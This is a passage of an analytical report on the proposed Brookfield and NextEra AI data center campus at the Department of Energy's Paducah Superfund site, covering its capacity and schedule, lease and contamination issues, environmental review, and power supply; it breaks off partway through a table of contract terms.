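Big Rivers has 1,114 megawatts of capacity, including power it buys under contract. The campus at full load could use 1.6 times that much, so the plan depends on NextEra. The electricity would presumably pass from NextEra to Big Rivers, then to Jackson Purchase and finally to Brookfield. Brookfield can't be sure of its power until those agreements are in place, and NextEra has little reason to build so much generation until it is sure of the data center.

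### Capacities and dates

The capacities and starting dates in the table come mainly from the project's fact sheet (Paducah American Energy Hub (2026)).

| Part of the project | Builder | Capacity | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Brookfield | Up to 1,800 megawatts | As early as 2028 |
| Batteries | NextEra | Up to 2,600 megawatts | As early as 2028 |
| Gas plant | NextEra | Up to 2,000 megawatts | As early as 2032 |
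| Whole project | All partners | Not applicable | Complete in 2031 (DOE) or 2032 (companies) |

The 1,800 megawatts are the data center's utility capacity, the most that the whole campus could draw. Its compute capacity, the part available to the computers, would be a little over 1,200 megawatts, according to NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026). The rest has to cover cooling, electrical losses and any reserve. The companies also advertise 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation resources," which includes batteries that only store electricity. The only new generation is the gas plant's 2 gigawatts.

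The Department of Energy (DOE) said it expects construction to finish in 2031, while the companies said in a joint release the same day that the campus would be "fully constructed in 2032." DOE might be counting only the data center, but the companies' date also refers to the campus. The later date is more credible for the project as a whole because the gas plant will start in 2032 at the earliest and could easily be delayed.

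Brookfield has said only that the first parts of the data center could start operating in 2028, but Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) describes the whole 1.8-gigawatt data center as operational by 2028. The local agency also expects the gas plant "by 2032," while the fact sheet's wording is "as early as 2032."

DOE expects development to take six to 18 months and construction to take one to two years. If development starts with the July 2026 selection, the first data center would be ready between January 2028 and January 2030. The 2028 date is therefore possible, but it leaves little room for delay in the lease, the permits or the grid connection.

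If the data center starts in 2028, it will also open about four years before the gas plant. The batteries could be running by then, but they would need another source of power to charge them. NextEra says it will add generation in stages as the campus grows, which is hard to reconcile with a gas plant that starts in 2032 at the earliest. Unless NextEra brings other generation into service first, the data center will initially have to use power from existing plants.

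### What the $100 billion means

The partners' descriptions of the $100 billion differ. DOE says that more than $100 billion in private money will be invested in Paducah. At the launch, Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the investment "the first phase" of the firm's plans in western Kentucky, so the final total could be higher. But in the written release, Flatt called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure," which could mean that Brookfield will spend the $100 billion across many sites, starting with Paducah.

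Press coverage is also confusing because it may refer to two different sums of $100 billion. *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes both a campus worth "up to" $100 billion and a $100 billion AI fund.

The most specific explanation is a note on the project's website, NextEra Energy Resources' *Paducah American Energy Hub*, which describes the $100 billion as an estimate for the first 20 years, subject to change. That would average $5 billion a year. Computing equipment wears out or becomes outdated much faster than buildings, so a 20-year total could include replacing it several times. If it does, comparing the $100 billion with the construction cost of another project, such as General Matter's $1.5 billion plant, would be misleading.

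### What the partners still have to sign

DOE's selection of the companies is not a final deal. The companies said in their release that the project is "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation." DOE did not mention this condition in its own release, but said that the Kentucky Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, must approve the power service agreement. The partners say the project is in its early stages, and they have not decided where to put the gas plant and batteries.

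Brookfield needs a lease from DOE, an electricity agreement, construction funding and customers for the computing space. The project's FAQ describes the expected users only as "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies." Signing a tenant well before the campus opens matters because a long contract with a financially strong company makes it much easier to borrow money for construction.

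Another data center project in western Kentucky has a more advanced deal. The developer TeraWulf plans a campus at Hawesville, in Hancock County, which is also in Big Rivers' territory. TeraWulf has a 20-year lease with the AI company Anthropic worth about $19 billion, and Google has agreed to back the debt, according to news compiled on *Brookfield*, a page in Baxtel's industry directory.

As of early December 2026, DOE and the companies do not appear to have announced a signed lease, a tenant or financing for Paducah. Baxtel still listed the campus as planned in mid-November. The latest sign of progress comes from a long-term plan that Big Rivers filed with the state on September 29. The cooperative had received 31 inquiries about data centers, and five had advanced beyond "initial stages," according to *Western Kentucky utility projects keeping its existing fossil fuel-fired power plants*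 (Niemeyer, 2026). The five were Paducah, the Hancock County project and three that Big Rivers described as confidential and still under preliminary evaluation. Paducah is therefore further along than most of the proposals the cooperative has seen, but not necessarily close to construction.

No tenant has been named, but that is weak evidence that Brookfield doesn't have one. The company behind a planned data center in Mason County, in northeastern Kentucky, remained unnamed for two years before the county approved an agreement with Meta in October 2026. The lack of an announced lease may be stronger evidence that none has been signed, since DOE publicized the project heavily in July and would have good reason to publicize a lease too.

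DOE's rules on foreign ownership could complicate the financing. A lease that involves foreign owners needs a security review, and a company needs DOE's written consent to transfer its rights to a foreign-influenced business. Brookfield invests for institutions and individuals around the world, so it may have to structure the project to fit these rules.

### How Portsmouth and Savannah River compare

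In March 2026, DOE announced a similar data center project at another former enrichment plant, Portsmouth in Ohio, according to ABC News. Portsmouth was not among the four sites DOE had chosen in July 2025. DOE says the Paducah partnership builds on the model it announced at Portsmouth. If so, problems with contracts or construction there could give Paducah some early warning, but four months is a short lead for projects that will take years.

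Savannah River is at about the same stage as Paducah. DOE has chosen a developer for each site, but neither developer has a lease yet. Earlier in July 2026, DOE said it had picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for an AI data center and an on-site power plant.

The two projects differ more in their use of land. DOE expected to lease 250 to 450 acres at Savannah River, while Brookfield's data center alone would take up about 600 acres at Paducah. Amentum's power plant would be on the federal site, but NextEra's gas plant and batteries may be off-site, on land the company would have to obtain separately.

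## Leasing and building on a Superfund site

### The land on offer

Brookfield would build the data center on the western part of the U.S. Department of Energy's (DOE) Paducah property. Summaries of DOE's solicitation describe a 785-acre tract there, and Barber reported that DOE licenses much of it to Kentucky's wildlife agency for recreation. Much of the tract is therefore open land, but it belongs to the same Superfund site as the enrichment buildings.

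DOE has marked out three parcels for leasing:

| Parcel | Area | Part of the property | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 100 acres | South | General Matter |
| B | About 785 acres | West | Brookfield, if it signs a lease |
| C | About 188 acres | Probably southeast | None announced |

Together the parcels cover about 1,073 acres, or 30% of the property. The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel B)* (2026) does not name the AI project, but its acreage matches that in the solicitation. The area in DOE's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel C)* (2026) matches a southeastern tract that DOE had earlier prepared to transfer outright.

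The published acreages for the AI project differ partly because they measure different things. In December 2025 Akers gave "up to 700 acres," although the solicitation already said 785. The lower figure may be rounded, or it may leave out land that is hard to build on. The fact sheet from the Paducah American Energy Hub lists 600 acres for the data center, 200 for the gas plant and 300 for the batteries, 1,100 in all. These are total site areas, and the equipment would cover only part of each. Even so, a 600-acre data center site on Parcel B would leave

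785 − 600 = 185 acres

That is slightly too little land for the gas plant and far too little for the batteries. At the listed sizes, at least 315 acres would have to come from elsewhere.

### What is known about contamination there

DOE links the land to the Kentucky Ordnance Works, where TNT production could have left explosive residues in the soil. But the ordnance works covered 4.5 times as much land as DOE now owns, so a parcel could have been part of it without containing a production line. Old aerial photographs and soil samples are the usual way to check a parcel for past production and residues.

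The Southwest Plume starts on the same side of the plant as Parcel B, but in 2022 it barely crossed the no-trespassing line. The Northwest Plume is far more contaminated beyond that line and would matter more if Parcel B extends far enough north. Bayou Creek is also worth checking because it receives runoff from the west side of the plant.

According to a Department of Energy cleanup report, the department has surveyed its land outside the fence, including land in the wildlife area, for radiation and visible waste. Such a survey can find radioactive debris or a dumped drum, but it can't detect solvent tens of feet underground.

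The Department of Energy (DOE) does not appear to have published a full set of sampling results for Parcel B, but it did publish one for Parcel A. Its *Transmittal of the Leasing Data Package for Leasing Parcel A* (2025) includes evidence from photographs going back to 1943, site inspections, and tests of soil, sediment and groundwater. DOE found no record of hazardous substances being disposed of on the parcel or released there in reportable quantities. Two former waste areas on the parcel needed no further action. PCBs were found in 3 of 28 samples of deeper soil, at no more than 0.3 parts per million, and DOE concluded that the land was safe for industrial use.

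That result is encouraging for Parcel A but a poor guide to Parcel B, which is nearly eight times as large and on a different side of the plant. The groundwater summary for Parcel A also covers the McNairy Formation, but the main plumes are in the gravel above it.

### Power equipment on neighboring land

DOE describes the power equipment as "at or near" the campus, and the companies expect it to be nearby, according to the Paducah American Energy Hub's FAQ.

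If NextEra builds the gas plant on private land, it will not need a DOE lease, which EPA would have to approve. It would deal instead with the landowner and with state and local authorities. This could be simpler, and it would give local government more influence over the gas plant than over the data center.

Private land near the plant may be contaminated. Two groundwater plumes extend north beyond DOE's property, and owners who signed the water policy have agreed not to drill wells. A buyer would want its own environmental survey, partly so it could later show what was already in the ground. Running power lines to the campus would probably still require some digging on federal land.

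### How DOE can lease land during a cleanup

When the government transfers contaminated land by deed, section 120(h) of the Superfund law generally requires it to promise that it has taken all necessary cleanup measures. DOE can't yet make that promise for much of Paducah. A lease avoids the problem because DOE remains the owner and keeps responsibility for the old contamination.

The main authority for the lease is the Hall Amendment, which Congress passed in 1993. It lets DOE lease land it doesn't need at facilities that are closing or changing their mission. DOE can also lease land under the Atomic Energy Act, as Perkins Coie notes, but for Parcel B DOE cites the Hall Amendment, which gives EPA a role in the decision.

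EPA's role is narrower at Paducah than at most Superfund sites. A joint policy from the Department of Energy and EPA (1995) explains that DOE is the lead agency for cleanup on its own land. The U.S. Code applies state cleanup laws to federal facilities that are not on the National Priorities List. Paducah is on the list, so Kentucky relies more on the Federal Facility Agreement and hazardous-waste law.

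The leasing process has five main steps. The *Joint DOE/EPA Interim Policy Statement on Leasing Under the "Hall Amendment"* (1998) sets out most of them, and the Federal Facility Agreement sets the notice period.

1. DOE tells EPA and Kentucky about the planned lease at least 90 days in advance.
2. DOE prepares a leasing data package, which describes the contamination, the risks and the proposed restrictions.
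3. DOE determines that the lease, with its restrictions, is consistent with safety and with protecting public health and the environment.
4. EPA has 60 days to agree or object.
5. If EPA agrees or does not answer in time, DOE can sign.

EPA can therefore block a lease by objecting, but not by staying silent. It can also reject a package for insufficient data, and DOE then has to revise it and apply again.

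Parcel A went through this process fairly quickly, taking a little over five months from notice to lease. DOE gave notice on March 20, 2025, sent a revised package on June 24 after both regulators had commented, and had signed the lease with General Matter by August 28. The same period from Brookfield's selection would end around New Year 2027, so the lack of a signed lease in early December 2026 is not a sign of trouble. A larger parcel with a more complicated history could reasonably take longer.

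The policy allows a lease of up to 10 years, with options to renew if DOE's field manager finds that a longer term would promote national security or the public interest. The partners' $100 billion estimate covers 20 years, and a lender would be unlikely to finance such a project without firm rights to stay, so Brookfield will presumably need renewal options from the start. EPA would then have to consider the risks over the full period, including renewals.

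### Restrictions, liability and unexpected contamination

A lease can contain institutional controls. General Matter's lease, for example, allows only industrial use of the land. The water policy also covers Parcel A. Brookfield would lose little if DOE banned wells on Parcel B, since the project may use the plant's existing water supply from the Ohio River.

Under the 1998 policy, DOE generally pays for contamination from before the lease, and the tenant pays for anything that it or its subtenants release. The tenant needs insurance or a bond to cover its share. Any sublease must include these duties too, which could matter if AI companies rent whole buildings from Brookfield.

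The division works only if both sides know what was in the ground at the start. According to the Department of Energy, General Matter's lease required the company to review records and visit the site itself. If that review raised concerns, the company would sample soil, groundwater and soil vapor. Brookfield has good reason to sample more thoroughly, because a gap in the baseline data could lead to a dispute over money years later.

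Some contamination would be easy to trace. A data center has no use for TCE or technetium-99, so either one would almost certainly be DOE's responsibility. Diesel from backup generators would be Brookfield's, unless someone found old fuel in the same place. PFAS could be harder to trace, because DOE has already found it near a former fire training area and a new campus might use firefighting foam that contains it.

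If a crew digs up soil containing PCBs and spreads it elsewhere, the builder has caused a new release of pollution that originally came from DOE. Under the Superfund law (*42 USC 9620*), federal agencies are liable in the same way as private parties and everyone else's liability is unaffected, so the law does not put all the liability on the government.

Brookfield can ask DOE to cover claims against it that arise from DOE's own contamination. Federal rules on transferring former weapons sites for economic development (10 CFR Part 770) let DOE agree to indemnify a tenant in this way, except for harm the tenant contributed to. DOE cites these rules in its Parcel B notice, but this does not show that it has offered an indemnity.

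Delay could cost the developer more than the cleanup. If workers found a patch of old solvent under a planned building, DOE would probably have to deal with it, but its cleanup budget depends on Congress, and its regulators would have to agree on a method. Meanwhile, Brookfield would have to pay idle crews and interest. Perkins Coie advises bidders at all four AI sites to consider that the government is offering the land "as is, where is." This suggests that Brookfield would bear much of the cost of waiting unless it negotiates an exception.

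Few of the terms for Brookfield are public beyond the general conditions in the Request for Offer. DOE does not appear to have disclosed the rent, lease length, insurance or any indemnity for Parcel B. At Oak Ridge, DOE's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) included a draft ground lease. For Parcel A, DOE sent a redacted lease to the regulators. Releasing a similarly redacted lease for Parcel B would let residents check how costs are divided without revealing commercial secrets.

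### Digging above a plume

The main plumes lie in gravel beneath roughly 20 to 80 feet of silt and clay, so an ordinary foundation would not reach them, though depth still matters.

Suppose that Brookfield digs a 12-foot pit where the silt is 50 feet thick. The water in the gravel contains 100 µg/L of TCE, 20 times the drinking-water limit. This water is under pressure and would rise to 15 feet below the surface in a well. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements from Parcel B.)

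The pit leaves 38 feet of silt above the gravel. If the silt weighs 120 pounds per cubic foot, it presses down with

38 × 120 = 4,560 pounds per square foot

The water in the gravel pushes up with

(50 − 15) × 62.4 = 2,184 pounds per square foot

The silt is about twice as heavy as it needs to be, so the floor of the pit should hold. Builders would still have to remove rainwater and any water that seeps from the silt, and test that water before releasing it, but they would not have to pump from the plume.

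A 35-foot pit would leave only 15 feet of silt, with a weight of 1,800 pounds per square foot. The water could then lift the floor and break through. To prevent this, builders would have to lower the pressure by pumping from the gravel. At 100 gallons per minute for 90 days, they would remove

100 × 1,440 × 90 ≈ 13 million gallons

This water would contain about 0.9 gallons of TCE, a third of what DOE's Northwest system took in during the second half of 2025. The water would need treatment, and someone would need permission to discharge it.

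The pumping would also draw the plume toward the pit. At the illustrative speed used earlier, 1 foot per day, and with gravel 30 feet thick, about 7.5 cubic feet of water a day flows through each foot of the aquifer's width. The pumps would remove about 19,250 cubic feet a day, as much as normally flows through a strip half a mile wide. DOE saw readings shift after it began pumping from new wells in the Northeast Plume. A data center has little reason to dig 35 feet down, so the simplest protection is to keep foundations shallow.

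### Piles, vapor and pavement

Heavy buildings on soft silt sometimes need piles, which can reach the gravel even when a foundation doesn't. A pile driven through contaminated silt may push solvent down or leave a narrow gap along its side through which more could sink. Where the gravel contains pools of solvent, a pile that continues into the McNairy Formation could open a path there too. Builders can spread the weight over a thick slab, stop the piles above the gravel, or drill inside a sealed casing. For any of these options, they need to know where the contamination is before the design is final.

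TCE vapor can rise through soil and enter a building. Air touching groundwater with 100 µg/L of TCE can contain roughly 30,000 µg/m³. EPA's standard screening method assumes that the soil and the building's ventilation dilute this vapor a thousandfold. That would leave 30 µg/m³ indoors, several times the level at which EPA would want to investigate a workplace further.

The real concentration above Paducah's gravel would probably be much lower. The silt holds its own water, which moves mainly downward, so vapor from the plume would have to pass through cleaner water first. Shallow solvent in the silt is a more serious source. A membrane and vent pipes under the floor can control the vapor, and they are much cheaper to install during construction than afterward.

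In an example from the 1998 policy, the agencies leave TCE-contaminated groundwater out of the risk calculation because the lease bans using the water. That is reasonable for drinking water, but it isn't sufficient for a large construction project, because the ban doesn't prevent exposure to vapor and builders may pump groundwater without intending to use it.

Roofs and pavement would reduce the rain that soaks into the ground. If they covered 240 acres of the campus, and 5 inches of rain a year had previously reached the groundwater there, the groundwater would lose about 33 million gallons a year, or 62 gallons per minute. DOE's two pumping systems together extract 372 gallons per minute. The change would be large enough to include in DOE's groundwater model, but not necessarily harmful. With less water moving through the contaminated silt, less solvent would wash down into the gravel.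 A stormwater pond would have the opposite effect because it concentrates water in one place, and it could push a plume sideways.

### Sharing the site with cleanup crews

Any DOE monitoring wells on the leased land would have to remain accessible. Moving one would interrupt a record that may go back decades. Under the 1998 policy, leases on land where cleanup is unfinished must let the government and its contractors enter, after reasonable notice, to drill, take samples, and build new pumping wells and treatment facilities.

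This right protects the cleanup but could cause problems for Brookfield. Its tenants will want tight security and minimal disturbance, but a future extraction well might have to go in the middle of a car park or next to a cooling system. DOE and Brookfield could avoid much of this conflict by reserving corridors for wells and pipes before they agree on the campus layout.

Construction traffic will be harder to separate from cleanup traffic. DOE expects the project to create about 8,000 construction jobs, compared with about 1,400 people now working at the site. Even if only some of the construction workers are there at once, they may share roads with crews removing uranium and asbestos from the old buildings. Preparation for a possible waste disposal cell would begin in late 2030, before the campus is complete.

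The large demolition jobs will not start until late 2031. By then much of the data center may be running, with air intakes that need protection from dust and staff who need to know what to do if a UF6 cylinder leaks. The campus and the cleanup will need a joint emergency plan well before then.

### The environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. An agency prepares a detailed environmental impact statement when it expects significant effects, and a shorter environmental assessment when it is unsure. It can use a categorical exclusion, which requires neither document, for routine actions that seldom have significant effects.

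In its May 2026 determination, the Department of Energy (DOE) used an exclusion for the Parcel B lease, which it classified as a "property transfer." DOE checked boxes stating that there were no extraordinary circumstances and no segmentation. Segmentation means splitting a project into parts so that each seems too small to need a full review. DOE applied the same exclusion to Parcel C and, in DOE's *Lease of Real Property (Leasing Parcel A)* (2026), to General Matter's land.

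The exclusion is easier to justify for signing a lease than for building the campus. Signing a lease does not disturb the land, and other permits may bring further reviews. But DOE's rules have limited this exclusion to transfers whose foreseeable uses would not significantly change the property's environmental effects. A data center was a foreseeable use, because DOE had invited offers for data centers on this land six months earlier. Replacing part of a wildlife area with one of the country's larger data centers is a significant change, so the exclusion is weak support for the project as a whole.

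The Department of Energy's *Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant Final Environmental Assessment* (2015) examined the possible lease or sale of land at the site. After about six weeks of public comment, DOE concluded in December 2015 that such transfers would have no significant impact. The study may still be useful for describing wetlands, wildlife and past contamination, but it came ten years before DOE asked for data center proposals and can't replace a study of this campus.

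Perkins Coie expected the winning projects to need further federal permitting under NEPA, the Superfund law and the National Historic Preservation Act. It also said the extent of any fast-tracking was hard to predict because DOE had replaced its NEPA regulations with new procedures. The partners say they are conducting technical and environmental analyses. These will guide the companies' own design and are not a federal review open to public comment.

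DOE does not appear to have announced an environmental assessment or impact statement for the AI campus, so the leasing data package may be the first detailed public document about Parcel B. Under the 1998 policy, DOE should make the package available by the time it asks EPA to approve the lease. The package would cover contamination and safety, but it might contain little about the combined effects of the projects.

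### The call for an independent study

Protect McCracken County, a residents' group formed to oppose the new enrichment plants, wants an independent assessment of all the projects together. Erica Moore, who helped start the group, suggested in May that the enrichment companies share the cost with any AI company that came to the site. In July she told Niemeyer that the group was not against development in general but was mainly concerned about building on a Superfund site. She said it wanted the independent assessment because "nobody's doing it."

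Paducah's mayor, George Bray, replied that such a study was not "really in the cards." He pointed out that the federal government controls the land and said it was unclear who would pay for the study or choose the firm. He thought local regulation and oversight could still protect residents.

A study doesn't require control of the land, though Bray is right that neither the city nor the county can order DOE to commission one or to wait for the results. Much of the groundwater data is already public, and an outside firm could use it to model what happens if several companies pave, dig and pump at the same time. The firm would need DOE's permission only to collect new samples on the property. Moore had already suggested that the companies might pay, although they would have to agree.

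The choice of firm is a more serious problem, since a study would not look independent if developers both paid for it and picked its author. The county could select the firm and have the companies pay into a separate account. The county would also have more leverage over the gas plant and batteries if they are built on private land, where Bray's point about federal control doesn't apply.

Moore's strongest argument is that separate reviews can miss the projects' combined effects. DOE has issued one exclusion for each parcel, and Global Laser Enrichment's plant, outside DOE's fence, has its own approvals. All these projects could affect the same roads, drainage and emergency services. DOE could address the concern by publishing a combined assessment and asking outside experts to check it, but it has shown no sign of planning one.

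Not every local body shares the group's doubts. In *Artificial Intelligence on DOE Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Site* (2025), Paducah CAB, the citizens' board that advises DOE on the cleanup, recommended using the site's land, infrastructure and workforce for AI data centers. But the board made that recommendation a year before anyone knew the size of the project, and a supporter of reuse can still want a better study of its effects.

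### Can reuse and cleanup proceed together?

The Department of Energy says the site can support large-scale AI infrastructure "while continuing environmental cleanup." This is plausible for most of the cleanup, because the worst solvent contamination is under C-400 and the largest demolition jobs are inside the old industrial area, while much of Parcel B is open land to the west. Under the 1998 policy, leases also should not affect cleanup deadlines unless the regulators agree.

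The first part of the data center could open in 2028, but DOE won't submit its draft decision on the site's soil, creeks and burial grounds until spring 2029. If Parcel B contains contamination that this decision is meant to address, Brookfield could be building there before anyone has chosen the remedy. DOE would have to choose a remedy for that land early, leave the land out of the lease, or risk having to dig around new buildings.

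Reuse could speed up the cleanup by bringing in money. The Hall Amendment lets DOE spend rent on environmental restoration at the same facility if Congress authorizes it in advance. But the sums would probably be small. At an illustrative rent of $10,000 an acre per year, Parcel B would bring in

785 × $10,000 = $7.85 million

or about 2.4% of the $330 million a year that the cleanup needs on average. Savings on maintenance could add something, and DOE gave reducing the site's footprint as the purpose of land transfers in its Department of Energy's *Finding of No Significant Impact*. Mowing and guarding open land can't account for much of a $17 billion program, though.

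A tenant worth billions of dollars might help indirectly by pressing Congress and DOE to keep the cleanup on schedule, but it might equally press DOE to postpone noisy or dusty demolition next to its buildings.

The lease is more likely to narrow the cleanup on the parcel itself. Soil that is safe for an adult who works there may not be safe for a child who lives there, so an industrial-use restriction allows DOE to leave more contamination in place. This can be a sensible use of limited money, and nobody has proposed building houses on Parcel B. But the restriction may have to outlast the data center. The lease should therefore specify the condition in which Brookfield must return the land, and DOE should keep enough access to finish the cleanup if a later use requires it.

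The project changes very little about the cleanup of the plumes, C-400 and the process buildings. DOE would still need the same remedies and approvals, and it would still lack most of the money for the work.

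## Supplying and paying for the electricity

At full load the campus would use 1,800 megawatts, slightly more than the enrichment plant normally drew in 2012. DOE and the companies present the old plant's grid connection as one of the site's main advantages. Part of that connection has been scrapped or soon will be, and one of the two power stations built to supply the plant, at Joppa, closed in 2022.

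### What remains of the old connection

Lines at 161 kilovolts (kV) once brought power to four switchyards inside the fence, where transformers reduced it to about 14 kV for the plant's own circuits. In 2020 DOE approved the removal of the transformers, circuit breakers, overhead conductors and unneeded towers, at an estimated cost of $30 million to $35 million (U.S. Department of Energy, *Switchyard, Transmission Tower, and Auxiliary Equipment Dismantlement and Disposition*, 2020). A revised approval (U.S. Department of Energy, *CX 270989*, 2026) is dated June 8, seven weeks before the AI campus announcement. Losing this equipment probably matters little to the campus, because it served the process buildings and a data center on the western land would need its own substations.

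The power lines outside the plant's fence matter more than those inside it, and their owners have been rearranging them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CX 451.1a-058* (2020) covers a 2017 plan that let Electric Energy, Inc. disconnect two of its three lines from a plant switchyard and connect them to Kentucky Utilities lines. Under the department's *CX 270470* (2020), the site's remaining 14 kV system would draw power from a new TVA substation east of the plant. The department's *CX-270709* (2023) covers a rebuild of six 161 kV lines that run from the Joppa switchyard to TVA's Shawnee station and a substation at Grahamville. NextEra already has a stake in the local grid because in 2021 it bought GridLiance, the transmission company that owns the Joppa switchyard.

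It is less clear how much power could reach the site today. Summaries of the Request for Offer files from the U.S. Department of Energy list an electrical capacity of 3,000 megawatts, which is close to the old plant's peak design load. The same summaries put current use at about 10 megawatts, with an easy upgrade to 82 and potentially more than 500 for a data center. The 500-megawatt figure is probably the better guide to what the surviving lines could support, and it is 28% of what the campus would need.

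Five 161 kV circuits serve a maximum of 482 megawatts at the former aluminum smelter at Hawesville, where TeraWulf plans its data center. At the same ratio, Paducah would need about 19 such circuits. It would likely need fewer, because the Hawesville circuits probably have spare capacity in case one fails, and NextEra could use a higher voltage. At the same current, a 345 kV line carries about 2.1 times as much power as a 161 kV line. Greater Paducah Economic Development says the project will include regional transmission improvements, but the companies do not appear to have published a list of these improvements, their route or their cost.

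### Connecting to the regional grid

Big Rivers belongs to the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid and wholesale power markets in all or part of 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. Energy prices vary by hour and location. A separate annual auction pays power plants to be available, and utilities must buy enough of this "capacity" to cover their customers' peak demand plus a reserve.

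Paducah is on the edge of MISO's territory, and TVA and Kentucky Utilities, which are not MISO members, have lines nearby. Having several systems nearby gives the campus more possible sources of power, but a large new load can change the flows on all their lines, so each operator may ask for its own studies and upgrades.

A large customer usually connects in four steps:

1. The customer tells the utility how much power it needs and when.
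2. Engineers model the grid with the new load, including what happens if a major line or power plant fails.
3. They identify the upgrades, and the customer pays a deposit toward the cost. TeraWulf's contract requires a deposit equal to the full estimate, with a correction once the actual cost is known.
4. The utility obtains the remaining approvals. TeraWulf's contract needed those of the Kentucky Public Service Commission, MISO and the Rural Utilities Service, a federal agency that lends to cooperatives.

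Power plants go through a separate process, in which NextEra would apply to MISO or a neighboring system with a deposit and evidence that it controls the land. Grid engineers would then study the project alongside others and assign it a share of the upgrades. The batteries also need to be studied as a load, because they draw power when they charge. NextEra has not decided where to put the gas plant and batteries, which will make it hard to finish either application. If the gas plant is on private land, it will probably also need a certificate from Kentucky's siting board for power plants.

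DOE told bidders that the campus site lies outside every utility's certificated territory, the area in which a Kentucky utility has the exclusive right to sell power. At Hawesville, the local cooperative, Kenergy, has that right and a duty to provide service, but Jackson Purchase may have no such duty at the DOE site. If so, it is in a stronger position to refuse terms that would put its members at risk.

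### Two gigawatts of gas for 1.8 gigawatts of demand

Greater Paducah Economic Development expects the project to add 200 megawatts to the grid:

2,000 − 1,800 = 200 megawatts

The gas plant can meet the campus's full load without the grid only when the whole plant is running. If it had four 500-megawatt units, for example, it would produce 1,500 megawatts with one out of service, and the campus at full load would have to draw 300 megawatts from the grid. Gas turbines also lose some output in hot weather, when the data center's cooling needs are highest.

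MISO's capacity rules reduce the margin further. Suppose reserves and transmission losses add 10% to the campus's peak demand, and MISO counts the gas plant at 90% of its full output to allow for breakdowns. Big Rivers would need 1,980 megawatts of capacity for the campus, but the plant would supply only 1,800. The batteries can also count as capacity, so they could cover the shortfall.

The average surplus over a year would be larger. Data centers seldom run at their maximum, and if this one averaged 80% of its peak, it would use 1,440 megawatts. A gas plant available 90% of the time could produce an average of 1,800 megawatts, leaving 360 for other customers whenever running it was profitable. The companies' claim of a surplus is therefore reasonable for most hours. Their claim that it will lower energy costs is weaker, because a surplus of 200 megawatts is less than 0.2% of MISO's summer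 peak, which is more than 120,000 megawatts.

### What the batteries can do

The advertised 4.6 gigawatts is the sum of 2 gigawatts from a gas plant, which can run for weeks, and 2.6 gigawatts from batteries, which have to recharge after a few hours.

A battery's gigawatts show how fast it can deliver energy. How long it can keep going depends on its storage in gigawatt-hours, which the companies have not given. Many grid batteries run for four hours at full power. If these do too, they would hold

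2.6 × 4 = 10.4 gigawatt-hours

and could carry the whole campus for

10.4 / 1.8 ≈ 5.8 hours

Batteries also lose energy, and if they return 85% of what they take in, a full charge requires about 12.2 gigawatt-hours. The gas plant would need 61 hours to provide that using only its 200-megawatt surplus.

The batteries are better suited to shifting demand from one part of the day to another, which is their purpose according to the project's fact sheet. For example, they could run the campus for the grid's four busiest hours and recharge over 12 hours at night. The campus would draw nothing from the grid during those four hours, but its draw at night would rise from 1.8 to about 2.5 gigawatts, and its total consumption would rise by about 3%. This shift would help other customers on hot afternoons, when they would otherwise compete with the campus for power, but it would do little in a cold spell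 that lasts several days.

### The years before the gas plant

The data center could open in 2028, but the gas plant will start in 2032 at the earliest. If the campus used 500 megawatts throughout 2028 and grew by equal yearly steps to 1,800 in 2032, it would use about 35 million megawatt-hours from 2028 through 2031. The gas plant would need two years at full output to produce that much.

The electricity would most likely come from the MISO market, because Big Rivers has already arranged to supply TeraWulf that way. Big Rivers could also sign contracts with particular power plants, which would make prices more predictable. Either way, most of the electricity would come from existing plants.

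Big Rivers' own plants are a poor choice because they are too small to power the full campus and existing customers depend on them. Under TeraWulf's contract, Big Rivers has no obligation to serve the data center from those plants. If Big Rivers used some of their output for the Paducah campus, it might have to buy more expensive power for its other customers.

NextEra could install smaller gas turbines or engines on the site until the main plant is ready. The TeraWulf contract allows such equipment if Big Rivers consents. This equipment would reduce the need for new transmission, but small generators usually burn more fuel per megawatt-hour. Brookfield could also open the campus more slowly. A first phase of about 500 megawatts would match DOE's estimate of what the site's connection could support, so it is a more believable target for 2028 than 1,800 megawatts.

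### Turbines and gas supply

Large gas turbines are in short supply, and buyers often wait several years for delivery. NextEra may have an advantage because it is a very large customer and could move a turbine reserved for another project to Paducah. It does not appear to have announced an order for Paducah. Even after getting turbines, it would need a site, a grid agreement, permits and several years of construction, so a 2032 opening depends on decisions in the next year or two.

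The plant will probably be a combined-cycle design, in which exhaust heat from the gas turbines makes steam for another turbine. The project's FAQ points that way, because it describes a need for water both to produce electricity and to cool the generating units. An efficient plant of this type uses about 6,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas for each kilowatt-hour. At full output it would burn

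2,000,000 × 6,500 × 24 = 312 billion Btu a day

or about 300 million cubic feet. Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra to Build 2 GW of New Gas Plants* (2026) describes Kentucky as the western end of a pipeline system that reaches back toward Appalachia. Pipelines from the Gulf Coast cross the western part of the state too. A pipeline nearby is not enough, though, because other customers may already have reserved its capacity, particularly for winter. NextEra will need a firm reservation and probably a new branch line.

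The price of gas is also a large risk. If it rose by $1 per million Btu, a plant running all year at full output would cost about $114 million more to fuel. The power agreement will have to specify whether NextEra, Brookfield or the cooperatives pay that difference.

### How the cooperatives would sell the power

Neither cooperative would simply charge the campus its ordinary rates. Big Rivers has recently used special contracts under which it sells power wholesale to the local cooperative, which resells it to the customer at retail. One such contract, on file with the Kentucky Public Service Commission, covers a site in Paducah's Commerce Park.

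The most detailed example is Big Rivers' *Justified DataPower LLC/TeraWulf Inc. Retail Electric Service Agreement* (2026). Under it, Big Rivers buys energy and capacity from MISO for the Hawesville data center, and TeraWulf pays what they cost with no markup. TeraWulf also pays for transmission and for "adders," extra monthly charges that give the two cooperatives a profit on the deal. The main protections are:

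| Protection | What TeraWulf agreed to |
|---|---|
| Length | 15 years after construction, then five-year renewals |
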